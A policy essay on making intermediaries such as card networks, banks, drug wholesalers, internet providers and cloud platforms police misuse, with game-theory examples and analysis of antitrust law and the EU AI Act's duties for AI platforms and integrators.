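An acquiring bank accepts card payments on a seller's behalf and answers to the card network for them. Over two years, researchers placed test orders with 40 networks of shops that sold drugs or counterfeit software, and recorded which bank took the money. Midway through the study, Visa toughened its rules and its fines for banks. Drug and software companies then began making their own test purchases and reporting the results to the card networks, which pressed the banks to close the sellers' accounts. The accounts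 usually disappeared within 30 days.

The researchers tracked what happened to the next order after an account stopped working.

| Next order | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, after a complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, after a complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
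| Failed | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Pharmacies that drew complaints lost their bank but rarely went out of business. If anything, they were slightly more likely to be selling afterwards than pharmacies whose accounts had closed for other reasons. Software sellers that drew complaints did much worse. The percentages alone are weak evidence, because the groups are small and the complainants chose their targets, but McCoy and colleagues also read the sellers' own messages. In November 2011, one software network told its partners that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A forum member who had declared that the sun was setting on the trade wrote a week later that every such network had shut.

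One software manufacturer kept pursuing every seller, and every new account each seller opened, until even banks that specialised in risky clients had no reason to take these sellers. The campaign against pharmacies was less consistent, but it still hurt them, because a bank typically held back a tenth of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months. A seller that lost its account could lose more than $1 million with it.

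Some sellers found ways around the pressure. Two software networks kept their accounts by dropping the products of the manufacturer that complained. They went on selling counterfeits of other brands, because only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of its products. Pharmacies disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics, and the share of their transactions with a false label rose from about 10% at the start of the study to close to 70% by the end. Others asked new customers for photo identification to keep out undercover buyers, but this also turned away real customers. One promoter complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

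This arrangement met Kraakman's last two conditions unusually well. Few banks would accept such sellers, and an outsider could identify a seller's bank by making a small purchase. It also needed no new law, because the card networks could fine the banks under their contracts.

Card companies can apply the same pressure to legal material, where their own preferences matter more. Civitai is a site where people share AI image models, including many that produced sexual images of real people. In spring 2025, under pressure from its payment companies, it banned several kinds of extreme content and then all models that imitated real people. Two years of complaints from victims and journalists hadn't achieved as much. Its card processor still dropped it in May because it allowed legal AI-generated pornography. In July, the news site 404 Media found that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned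 models to Hugging Face. The payment companies had pushed one site into a change that many people wanted and some that the law didn't require, and nobody affected could appeal to them.

In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo argues that having large firms police others for the state helps regulators with few staff, but that badly designed rules give those firms broad authority with no accountability.

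### Banks and suspicious activity

Anti-money-laundering law puts a heavier and more explicit duty on middlemen than any other law described here. US banks must identify their customers, monitor transactions, and report anything suspicious to the Treasury. The law forbids them from telling the customer about a report.

A bank may face a huge fine for failing to report a criminal but almost no penalty for reporting an innocent customer, so banks report a great deal. The Treasury received about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 financial year. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018 and found that about 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The true share is probably higher, because the institute wants lighter rules and a report can be useful years later without anyone telling the bank. But the economist Előd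 Takáts showed in 2011 why the problem is hard to avoid. As fines for missed cases rise, banks report more doubtful ones, and investigators find it harder to spot the reports that matter, so past some point a higher fine makes the reports less informative overall.

Banks can also avoid the risk by dropping the customer. In 2018 Congress's auditors surveyed banks along the US border with Mexico and estimated that 80% had closed accounts for reasons connected with these rules. About as many had limited or refused accounts for customers in high-risk categories, because those customers drew extra scrutiny from regulators. Some of the customers were probably money launderers, but others were shops and farms that handled a lot of cash, and the banks had no reason to spend money telling them apart.

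Even so, a strict duty doesn't guarantee that a bank will do the work. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay about $3 billion. It had kept its compliance budget flat as its business grew, and for six years had left 92% of its transactions by volume outside its automatic monitoring. TD still filed plenty of reports, so a regulator that only counted them would have missed the problem.

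By Kraakman's conditions, banks are well placed to refuse criminals, since large sums are hard to move without a bank. They are much worse at identifying them. A $9,000 payment looks the same whether it came from a restaurant or a drug dealer, so the law makes banks very cautious but leads them to detect only a modest amount of crime.

### The opioid wholesalers

The wholesalers that supplied American pharmacies with opioid painkillers had much better information. For decades, federal rules had required them to run a system for spotting suspicious orders and to report those orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The rules listed unusual size, frequency and pattern as warning signs.

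Over two years in the mid-2000s, wholesalers shipped nearly 9 million hydrocodone pills to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. That is more than 20,000 pills per resident. The Justice Department said in 2017 that McKesson had processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 of them as suspicious.

A wholesaler earned money on every order it filled. If it refused one, the pharmacy could buy from a competitor and might move the rest of its business there too. The penalties were too small to outweigh this. McKesson paid $13 million in 2008 to settle claims against it and promised to improve, but in 2017 it paid $150 million to settle similar ones. The second payment was less than 0.1% of its annual revenue, although wholesalers' profit margins are thin. The Justice Department's inspector general also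 found in 2019 that the DEA had been slow to respond to the crisis, and that most of the suspicious-order reports it did receive had never reached its central database.

A pharmacy could also hide large purchases by splitting them among wholesalers. If each of three wholesalers flags orders above 10,000 pills a month, a pharmacy that buys 9,000 from each gets 27,000 without being flagged. The DEA had all the sales figures, but for years the wholesalers couldn't see each other's.

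States and thousands of cities and counties eventually sued. Under a settlement completed in 2022, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years. They also agreed to fund an independent clearinghouse that combines their shipping data, so that each can see how much a pharmacy receives in total. The settlement bars their sales staff from decisions about suspicious orders and requires the companies to report those orders and not ship them.

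US opioid prescriptions peaked in 2012 and had fallen by more than 40% by 2020, as doctors and insurers became more careful. The three companies had not yet agreed to the settlement, so it cannot explain that decline. Overdose deaths kept rising over the same years because illegal fentanyl had replaced pills as the main cause. The clearinghouse probably makes another case like Kermit easier to detect, although it was set up after most of the damage had been done.

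This case meets Kraakman's conditions better than any of the others. Pharmacies could lawfully get these drugs only from a registered supplier, and the orders from Kermit were very easy to notice. The duty still failed for years because gatekeeper liability can work under those conditions only if someone enforces it.

### What carries over to AI

For an AI intermediary, the two doubtful conditions give different answers for different duties.

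| Duty | Could the customer go elsewhere? | Could the intermediary tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute provider checks who is training very large models | Not easily, since few firms have enough chips | Mostly, from billing, unless a reseller hides the buyer |
| Platform cuts off accounts that use a closed model for hacking | Yes, to a downloadable model, perhaps a weaker one | Sometimes, since defenders ask similar questions |
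| Host removes a model after a complaint | Yes, copies survive elsewhere | Yes, once someone has pointed it out |
| Integrator stops a hospital's chatbot giving dangerous advice | The hospital has little wish to evade the check | Yes, if it can still see the conversations |

If AWS cuts off a customer, they can get Claude, a closed model, only from a few other firms, all of which need Anthropic's consent to offer it. The pharmacies had similar trouble finding a bank. But a customer who wants Qwen, an open model, can download it and run it on almost any rented machine. Strict duties placed only on platforms would therefore work better for closed models than for open ones, and might push some customers towards models that nobody monitors, much as FOSTA pushed advertisements abroad.

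Test purchases should work well for AI intermediaries too. A researcher could try to open an account through a reseller under an invented company name, or send a platform a series of plainly forbidden requests, and report the result to the developer. These tests would cost little and would catch firms that promise checks but don't make them. Testers would need legal protection, because most providers' terms forbid such tests. They would also have to repeat the tests, given how quickly the pharmacies adapted.

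If platforms are penalised for missing bad customers, they also need a reason not to suspend honest ones. Otherwise they will drop legitimate customers, as the border banks did. Honest security researchers are the most likely to suffer, because their requests look the most suspicious. A right to a quick outside appeal, with the platform paying if it loses, would discourage careless suspensions. Judging platforms by how many accounts they suspend or report would encourage needless suspensions and reports.

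Legislators would also have to decide which firms count as responsible, and firms might dispute the definition, as Amazon did with the word "distributor". AWS could plausibly call itself a logistics provider on Bedrock too, since Anthropic is the seller of Claude there. A definition based on what a firm does, such as running the model or holding the logs, would be harder to avoid than one based on who the seller is.

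Cox is relevant to a popular proposal to offer AI companies a safe harbour if they follow good safety practice. A firm that faces little risk of losing a lawsuit has little use for a safe harbour, so it can shape how firms respond to existing liability but can't replace that liability.

The wholesalers' history applies most directly to a platform that earns a commission on every token. Its sales staff will want to keep a large, suspicious account, and the settlement took that decision away from the wholesalers' sales staff. A platform could adopt the same rule on its own, but it would be harder for it to combine its records with those of other platforms. Without combined records, a thief who splits his requests among three platforms shows each of them only a third of his activity, just as the pharmacy with three wholesalers showed each of them only a third of its orders.

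## Whether a central firm can solve the coordination problem

Platforms that pooled their records could catch a thief who spreads requests among them, but each would have to rely on its rivals to do their share. A central firm that deals with all of them might assure each platform that the others will act, or punish those that don't. Whether the platforms need assurance or punishment depends on why they aren't already acting.

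### Ten cloud providers

Suppose ten rival cloud providers are each deciding whether to screen their customers, at a cost of 3 a year.

In one version of the problem, screening works only if all ten providers do it, because a criminal turned away by nine goes to the tenth. Screening lowers a provider's payoff by 3, and each provider gains 5 only if all ten screen. A provider therefore loses 3 if it screens alone and comes out 2 ahead if the other nine screen too. This is a coordination failure, and each provider will screen once it has a believable assurance that the others will.

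In another version, each provider that screens catches some criminals who would have harmed everyone, which is worth 0.5 to every provider, itself included. If all ten screen, each again gains 5, pays 3 and comes out 2 ahead. But if one provider stops while the others continue, it loses only its own 0.5 and saves 3, so it ends up 4.5 ahead. Assurance that the others will screen doesn't help, because a provider still does better by free-riding. Only a penalty of more than 2.5 would make screening the better choice.

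Now suppose a hub sells all ten something they need, such as chips, and makes screening a condition of supply.

| | Screening works only if all ten do it | Each screener helps everyone a little |
|---|---|---|
| What the condition does | Convinces each provider that the others will screen | Makes stopping cost more than it saves |
| What the supply must be worth to a provider | Very little, once they all believe it | More than 2.5 a year, or more than 10 if the hub catches only one cheat in four |
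| How long the hub must enforce it | Until all ten are screening | For as long as the scheme lasts |
| If one provider buys elsewhere and stops screening | The other nine lose 3 each | The other nine still gain 1.5 each |

The coordination problem is therefore easier to solve than the free-riding version, but the solution is more fragile. If screening cost one provider 6, it would refuse even with a perfect assurance, and the other nine would get nothing. The nine would benefit from paying it a little over 1 to join, since together they stand to gain 18. The free-riding version can survive three defectors, with the remaining seven still 0.5 ahead, but the seven would see the defectors earning 3.5 each.

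### Security that depends on other firms

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) shows that the same firms can face either problem, depending on what protection costs. Its main example is two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. Each airline can check the bags its own passengers hand in, but has no time to check bags transferred from the other. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a transferred bag.

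In their example, which uses unrealistically high risks to keep the sums simple, an airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in its own passengers' luggage. It also has a 10% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. Screening saves an airline 200 if the other airline also screens, but only 180 if it doesn't, because a bomb transferred from the other airline might destroy the plane anyway.

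At a cost of 185, each airline will therefore screen only if the other does. At a cost of 220, neither will screen, whatever the other does, although each would be better off if both screened than if it faced an expected loss of 280.

The difference affects how large a penalty must be and whether it can later be dropped. With ten airlines and the same risks, if screening costs 185, a fine of just over 4 would make them all screen, and the regulator could then drop it. If screening costs 220, the regulator would need a fine of about 39 to make them all start and would have to keep it above 20 for them to continue.

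Computer networks are harder to protect than airlines, because a virus can copy itself to every machine while a bomb explodes only once. With the same numbers and ten computers, protection is worth buying regardless of what the others do only if it costs less than about 77. The threshold for the ten airlines is 181. Kunreuther and Heal show that the threshold for computers falls towards zero as the network grows. A jailbreak that works on several platforms is more like a virus than a bomb, so a platform's willingness to invest in protection may depend heavily on what it expects its rivals to do.

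One remedy they suggest is an association whose members refuse bags from airlines that don't screen them. The airlines' trade body, IATA, already had a similar rule for tickets. The baggage rule would be a condition of supply that members enforce on each other.

Laboratory experiments suggest that people often miss the better outcome even when its benefits would cover its cost. In *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, Hess, Holt and Smith (2007) found that coordination failures were "pervasive" when everyone decided at once. Players did better when they could move one after another, which suggests that a large platform could help simply by being the first to take on a safety role publicly.

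*Facilitating Pareto-Optimal Coordination by Subsidies in Deterministic and Stochastic Payoff Settings* (Gong, Heal and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on whether making protection cheaper for a few players would lead the rest to buy it too. The 288 participants played in groups of six. In each of 20 rounds, a player could pay 32 to remove their own 40% chance of starting a loss of 100, but any other player who hadn't paid could still pass a loss on to them. Paying was worthwhile on average only if nearly everyone else paid. In some groups, the experimenters cut the price to 10 for two of the six players.

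In games where losses depended on chance, nearly everyone was paying by the end in 6 of the 12 groups with a subsidy, compared with 2 of the 10 groups without one. With so few groups, chance could explain that gap, but across the whole experiment individual players were clearly more likely to pay when their group had a subsidy. After the subsidy ended, players in the chance games kept paying at the same rate, 79%, while the rate in games with fixed losses fell from 74% to 68%. Safety spending is more like the chance games, so a temporary subsidy might be enough, but the players were students playing for small sums, without the shareholders and sales targets that firms have.

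For the free-riding version of the problem, *Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Kunreuther, Silvasi et al., 2007) found that players' willingness to invest depended strongly on whether they could learn what the other player had chosen. A central firm might therefore help somewhat just by publishing who screens, without punishing anyone.

### Who does the work in a star-shaped network

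A hub could also do the safety work itself and pass on the results. *Public goods in networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007) studies work that benefits whoever does it and their direct contacts. It finds that every network has a stable pattern in which some members contribute and others free-ride.

Suppose a hub is connected to ten platforms that have no contact with each other, and each of the eleven wants the benefit of 6 hours of threat research a week. If the hub does 6 hours, the platforms don't need to do any. But if each platform does 6 hours, the hub doesn't need to do any, because it already has the benefit of 60. In either case, nobody gains by changing their own hours alone, although the second arrangement uses ten times as much labour.

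The arrangement that takes fewer hours is also easier to upset. If each platform starts doing 0.1 hours of research, the hub gets 1 hour in total from them and cuts its own work to 5. Each platform then does 1 hour to make up the difference, which gives the hub 10 hours, so the hub stops. The platforms end up doing 6 hours each. A hub that pays for everyone's research out of self-interest may not keep doing so, and a contract or membership fee would be safer.

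In this example, platforms benefit only from the hub's research and their own. A clearing house passes each platform's findings to all the others, which avoids duplicated work but gives each platform less reason to do research. Bramoullé and Kranton find that adding a link to a network has both effects, and that a network with some links missing can be better overall.

### Infected computers in the Netherlands

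Internet providers have faced this problem with botnets, groups of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Much of the harm falls on strangers, who get the spam or the attacks, while the provider pays for the phone call to help its customer clean up. A 2010 study for the OECD by Michel van Eeten and others found that the networks of about fifty providers held roughly half of the world's infected machines, so a few firms could have done a lot if they had been willing to act.

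Nine Dutch internet providers set up a clearing house called AbuseHUB with the country's domain-name registry and its research network. The government paid part of the cost. AbuseHUB collects reports of infected machines and sends each member the reports about machines on its own network. Its members have over 90% of the Dutch broadband market.

van Eeten, Lone and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation*, compared the Netherlands with 61 other countries and the members with other Dutch networks. They counted infected internet addresses each day, using several sources, the longest of which covered 2011 to 2015. Dutch providers were among the cleanest in the world, but they had been before AbuseHUB started. Clean-up did speed up a little compared with other countries, but this also began before the launch. The evaluation calls the evidence on AbuseHUB's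 own effect inconclusive.

The international comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds. Van Eeten and colleagues write that countries with long-running anti-botnet schemes rank better than countries with new schemes or none. But in their averages for 2015, the countries without a scheme ranked cleaner than those with long-running ones on five of six measures. The comparison included only five countries without a scheme, among them Britain and Norway, and the researchers had picked them for being similarly developed.

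Within the Netherlands, networks outside AbuseHUB accounted for about 20% of infections in 2010 and 39% by the time of the evaluation, so members seem to have improved faster. AbuseHUB may have caused this, or the providers that joined may already have cared more about infections. The 2010 figure also comes from a smaller set of sources. The worst non-members were mostly small broadband companies and hosting firms, which benefited from a cleaner Dutch internet without paying for it.

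AbuseHUB gave its members better information but left them to decide what to do with it. At one stage, providers contacted a customer only after the infected machine had appeared in two independent sources. An infected machine typically has less than a 1% chance of appearing in two sources, so this rule meant ignoring more than 90% of the reports. On some measures, the worst member had ten times the infection rate of the best. Van Eeten and colleagues advised the government to work towards publishing figures for each provider, so that careful providers could stand out and free riders would have something to lose.

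### Card networks

Visa and Mastercard have much more power over their members than AbuseHUB does, because a shop that can't take cards loses customers immediately. They have used that power against counterfeiters and legal content, and also for security purposes.

Since 2004, the big card networks have shared a standard for protecting card data. In December 2006, Visa announced that it would fine banks up to $25,000 a month for each of their largest merchants that hadn't proved compliance by a deadline, and would offer $20 million in rewards to banks whose merchants complied. According to Visa, the share of the largest US merchants that had proved compliance rose from 12% in early 2006 to 77% at the end of 2007.

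That is a big change in under two years, but it measures certificates, not thefts. Target, a US retail chain, passed its assessment in September 2013, a few weeks before thieves began stealing the details of 40 million cards. Firms also seem to prepare for the yearly assessment rather than keep to the standard all year. Verizon, which sells these assessments, reported that only 28% of the organisations it checked in 2019 were fully keeping to the standard between assessments, down from 55% in 2016.

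In October 2015 the card networks changed who bears fraud losses, which needed less inspection. Chips make cards hard to copy, but they only help if the bank has issued a chip card and the shop has a terminal that reads it. US banks had usually covered losses from counterfeit cards used in shops, so a shop had little reason to buy a new terminal. Under the new rule, the loss falls on whichever side lacks the chip technology. If a thief copies a chip card's magnetic stripe and buys a $1,000 television at a shop with an old terminal, the shop's side pays. The bank pays if it never issued a chip card.

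This addresses both problems. Each side has a reason to upgrade as soon as the other does, and a side that holds out pays for the fraud it lets through. Visa counted about 392,000 US merchant locations taking chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million in 2019. It reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with the new terminals had fallen by 87% by March 2019. By contrast, the networks postponed the change at petrol pumps until 2021, and many stations put off the work.

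Some of the fraud moved online, where a chip doesn't help. The Federal Reserve's payments study estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, for a total increase of $0.4 billion. Online fraud was already growing, so the chip didn't cause all of the online increase.

An AI version of the rule might make a platform pay for the misuse of a stolen account if the platform hadn't offered the customer a standard protection, and make the customer pay if the customer had turned that protection off. But few harms from AI leave as clear a record as a disputed card payment, which the card networks can trace to a particular card and terminal, and in which somebody has always lost a known sum.

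### Companies that make DNA to order

Laboratories can order custom DNA by post, and a few sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus. In 2009, several of the largest manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to check the customer and the sequence. The consortium says its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

This is a good record for a voluntary scheme, since the checks cost money and experts have to spend time on false alarms. But a malicious customer needs only one careless supplier, so the other 20% poses a disproportionate risk. Non-members that skip the checks can also charge less or deliver sooner.

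Membership doesn't guarantee that the checks work, either. In a test published in 2024, researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them, including consortium members, shipped the fragments. Those members may have kept their promise, because software that looks for known sequences can miss a disguised one. A hub that made every company use the same weak test would not have stopped these orders.

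One response relevant to AI is that non-profit groups have started to offer free screening software, which reduces the cost of taking part. In the free-riding version of the ten-provider example, each provider would screen voluntarily, even without a penalty, if the cost fell from 3 to below 0.5.

The other response gives the central role to a large buyer. In April 2024, the US government published rules under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from companies that declare that they screen. In May 2025, the president ordered officials to revise or replace those rules. A buyer's condition can reach companies outside the consortium if they want that buyer's business, but a company can easily declare that it screens, and somebody still has to test whether it does.

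### Possible hubs for AI

The closest thing to AbuseHUB in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it includes companies that run large model-serving platforms as well as developers. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that the member firms signed in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information:

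- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and ways to poison training data;
- threats, such as who is attacking models and how;
- worrying capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, such as improving their safeguards or planning for incidents. So far they have shared only with each other. The Forum wants to bring in other frontier companies, explore sharing with governments and distribute safety tools more widely. It reports "concrete safety and security improvements" from the first year but gives no examples or numbers.

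Limiting the information to members is a sensible way to discourage free-riding, because companies must join to benefit. But it leaves out most of the chain. An integrator that builds hospital chatbots doesn't learn of a new jailbreak this way unless a member passes it on, and it has no direct way to share its own discoveries with members. The Forum also describes no penalty for a member that shares little, and no duty to screen customers. The arrangement can help with the coordination problem among companies that want to cooperate, but it can do little about a company that would rather save the money.

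The Frontier Model Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing could trigger a legal duty to report. That worry is reasonable after what happened to Claude Fable 5, though the Forum's member companies would also prefer lighter reporting rules.

Chip suppliers have more leverage. Nvidia sells most of the chips used for frontier AI, and could refuse to supply clouds that don't check their customers. However, Amazon and Google design some of their own chips, and a cloud keeps the chips it has already bought, so a refusal would only affect future orders. Nvidia would also have to audit how clouds check their customers, and would face the same conflict of interest as the opioid wholesalers, because it would lose a sale each time it refused to supply a cloud that failed the audit.

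For closed models, developers are better placed than clouds to act as the central firm, which fits the supply-chain data that put them ahead of clouds as chokepoints for models. A developer can set the same terms on every platform that offers its model, but rival developers can still undercut it. Anthropic tried this with a 30-day storage rule that applied on every platform at once, so no platform could win customers by offering the same model without it. But customers could still switch to OpenAI, which offered zero retention, and Anthropic softened the rule within months.

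Cloud providers could coordinate the many resellers and integrators below them. A provider could require resellers to identify their buyers and close the accounts of those that don't. This would help most with small firms that nobody else supervises. It would not reduce rivalry among the cloud providers themselves, and they would lose some of the resellers' business.

Insurers look promising in theory. In Kunreuther and Heal's airline example, an insurer that covers only one airline can offer a discount of about 180 for screening, which is less than the 185 that screening costs. An insurer that covers both can require both to screen and give each a discount of 200. No AI insurer is close to that position, because several compete and a company that dislikes the conditions can often go without insurance. Verisk could put the same security condition into many policies through its standard wording,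 but insurers can choose not to use that wording.

Government purchasing, the approach the DNA rules tried, might work better than any of these for companies that sell to the state. But a powerful buyer can also demand fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

### What competition law allows

Rivals that agree on safety rules may break the law even if the rules are good. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes two main tests that courts use. Courts normally condemn agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output without asking whether the agreement had benefits. For most other agreements, they weigh the agreement's benefits to competition against its harm to competition.

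Felstead applies this to proposals that developers should pause work when a model turns out to be dangerous. A developer that pauses alone, without an agreement, faces little antitrust risk. A contract in which all developers promise to pause could count as an illegal limit on output. A shared auditor that tells every developer to stop when one model fails is a hub. A court might agree to weigh the benefits and harms of that arrangement, but Felstead thinks it could still look like a coordinated restriction. Developers do not violate antitrust law if a law orders the pause.

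An agreement among rivals can be illegal even when a central firm organises it. In the 1990s, the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers not to sell certain toys to discount warehouse clubs. The makers were reluctant to give up those sales unless their competitors did too, so the retailer passed assurances between them. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that this was an illegal agreement among the makers, organised by the retailer. This is awkward for AI safety because solving a coordination problem takes the same kind of assurance, that each firm will act if the others do.

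Safety isn't a general excuse for restricting competition either. An engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down the ban and refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety.

For the ten cloud providers, US law would probably work out roughly as follows.

| Arrangement | Likely treatment |
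|---|---|
| A chip supplier decides alone to sell only to providers that screen | Usually lawful, but riskier if the supplier dominates its market |
| Providers share technical details of a fraud ring | Courts weigh it, and it is fairly safe if prices and sales plans stay out |
| An independent body writes a screening standard that any provider may use | Courts weigh it |
| Providers agree to refuse any customer who fails the standard | Uncertain, and dangerous if it also shuts out a competitor |
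| Providers agree to add the same screening charge to every bill | Illegal, even if the charge only covers the cost |
| A statute requires all ten to screen | Lawful |

The card networks show that the risk is real. Shops sued Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover, alleging that the networks had conspired to shift fraud losses onto shops on the same date. The networks denied this, but Visa and Mastercard later agreed to pay about $200 million to settle. A common date makes sense for a technology that both sides must adopt together, but to the shops it meant that no network would compete for their business by choosing not to shift the losses.

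Felstead points out that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter useful cooperation. Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 for guidance on what is allowed, and the Forum set up its sharing agreement with antitrust compliance in mind. But fear of antitrust law can also be an excuse for doing nothing, since little in that law stops a provider from screening its own customers or reporting a jailbreak to the developer of the affected model.

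### When the hub is wrong

A shared decision stops far more criminals than separate ones, but it also makes each mistake worse. Suppose each of the ten providers catches half of the criminals who apply and wrongly rejects 1% of honest customers, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If a criminal tries all ten, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will accept him. All ten will almost never reject the same honest customer.

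If the providers instead follow one hub with the same error rates, a criminal's chance of getting service falls to 50%. But 1% of honest customers, or 10,000 out of a million, can't buy from any provider. Security researchers are more likely to be among them than bakeries are.

A hub's failure can also affect all its clients at once. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. A hub that held ten cloud providers' records on suspicious customers would also attract thieves, and if its approval were enough to open an account anywhere, criminals would focus on fooling it.

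As a compromise, the hub could share warnings and let each provider decide whether to accept the customer. If each provider that receives a warning checks the customer again, and each check independently clears 90% of honest customers, a wrongly flagged customer can almost always find a provider willing to take them. The legal risk is also lower, because the providers haven't agreed to refuse anyone. But a criminal needs only one provider that ignores the warnings, and the hub can't penalize that provider if it leaves every decision to its members.

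## What the law now asks of intermediaries

Unlike a voluntary hub, a government can penalise a cloud provider that ignores a warning. But as of December 2026, most AI laws in Europe and the United States are written for developers and deployers. They apply to an intermediary mainly when it does something the law associates with one of those roles, such as selling a system under its own name. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, described cloud and model platforms as influential intermediaries that could be pivotal for monitoring risk and sharing information, but said the EU's AI Act "barely contemplates" them (CERRE, 2025).

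### When an integrator becomes a provider

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The provider has to manage the system's risks, document how it works and show that it meets the Act's requirements. Usually this is the firm that developed the system and sells it under its own name. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the EU's online copy of the amended text, lists three ways in which another firm takes over the role:

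- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Integrators are most likely to become providers of high-risk systems by changing a system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that connects to a general-purpose chat system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist. Although the company hasn't altered the chat system, using it for recruitment makes the company the provider of a high-risk system.

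If an integrator builds that tool for a retailer, though, the retailer may be the provider, because the Act's definition includes an organisation that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. So the integrator can avoid much of the cost by leaving its brand off the product, and can then charge the retailer for help with the paperwork. A software firm that sells the same tool to fifty retailers under its own brand doesn't have that option.

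Many changes are hard to classify, and the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on them in June 2026. Most of these cases come from Schnurr.

| Change | Does someone take on new provider duties? |
|---|---|
| A retailer adapts a system for ranking outside applicants so that it also assesses staff for promotion, with new data and video analysis | Probably, the retailer |
| The retailer uses the system for all its jobs and not only entry-level ones | Unclear |
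| The retailer lowers the shortlist cut-off, using the vendor's own settings | Unclear |
| HR staff rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise and compare CVs | Unclear |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one | Depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated this |

A vendor therefore pays more if it has a wide range of future changes assessed at the start, but this leaves its customers with less work because they are less likely to need a new assessment later.

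The rules are poorly suited to dangers that come from how several systems interact. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and another's to raise an alarm if a patient deteriorates on the ward. The ward system raises the alarm sooner for patients with high risk estimates. When the first vendor recalibrates its system, the estimates for elderly patients become more accurate, but the ward system now receives scores unlike those its vendor tested it on. It may then miss patients who are deteriorating, even though neither vendor has made a change that clearly counts as substantial. An integrator that connected the two systems could notice this problem, but Article 25 doesn't clearly assign it that task.

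None of these duties apply yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that, according to the law firm COBALT, came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. The original general date was 2 August 2026, so an integrator that prepared for it has already paid for work that its rivals can put off. The amendments also give the AI Office a wider role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

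The Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2026. They require the provider of the hospital's chatbot to make sure patients know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Complying costs the provider very little, but it doesn't improve the chatbot's advice about stitches.

### What suppliers have to hand over

When a firm takes over as provider, the original provider has to help it. Since the amendments, that help expressly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The team playing RobotCorp wanted something close to this from Google DeepMind and didn't have it.

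The original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which it could do with a sentence in its terms of use. But according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a supplier can't rely on its terms of service to exclude high-risk uses if its examples and sales material promote them. In that case, its own system may count as high-risk. To avoid the duties safely, a supplier would have to stop marketing to hospitals and recruiters, which could lose it more money than the documentation would cost.

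Platforms are more likely to come under a separate paragraph of Article 25, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for that system. The agreement must set out the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. Schnurr's companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), treats cloud companies that host models as such suppliers, so a recruitment firm that runs its product on Bedrock would need an agreement with AWS.

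The Act doesn't list what the agreement must contain and refers only to the generally acknowledged state of the art. The AI Office may publish model terms, but using them is voluntary. A large platform could therefore write one set of terms for all its customers, at little cost per customer, and a small recruitment firm would have little bargaining power to get more.

Schnurr worries that suppliers unsure how far their duties extend may instead stop serving high-risk uses such as medicine. CERRE, which published both of his papers, received support for the series from members including Microsoft and Apple. These members would presumably prefer narrow duties, though CERRE states that they are not responsible for the contents. Schnurr's worry seems most realistic for a small supplier with two or three hospital customers, because legal fees could exceed its profit from them.

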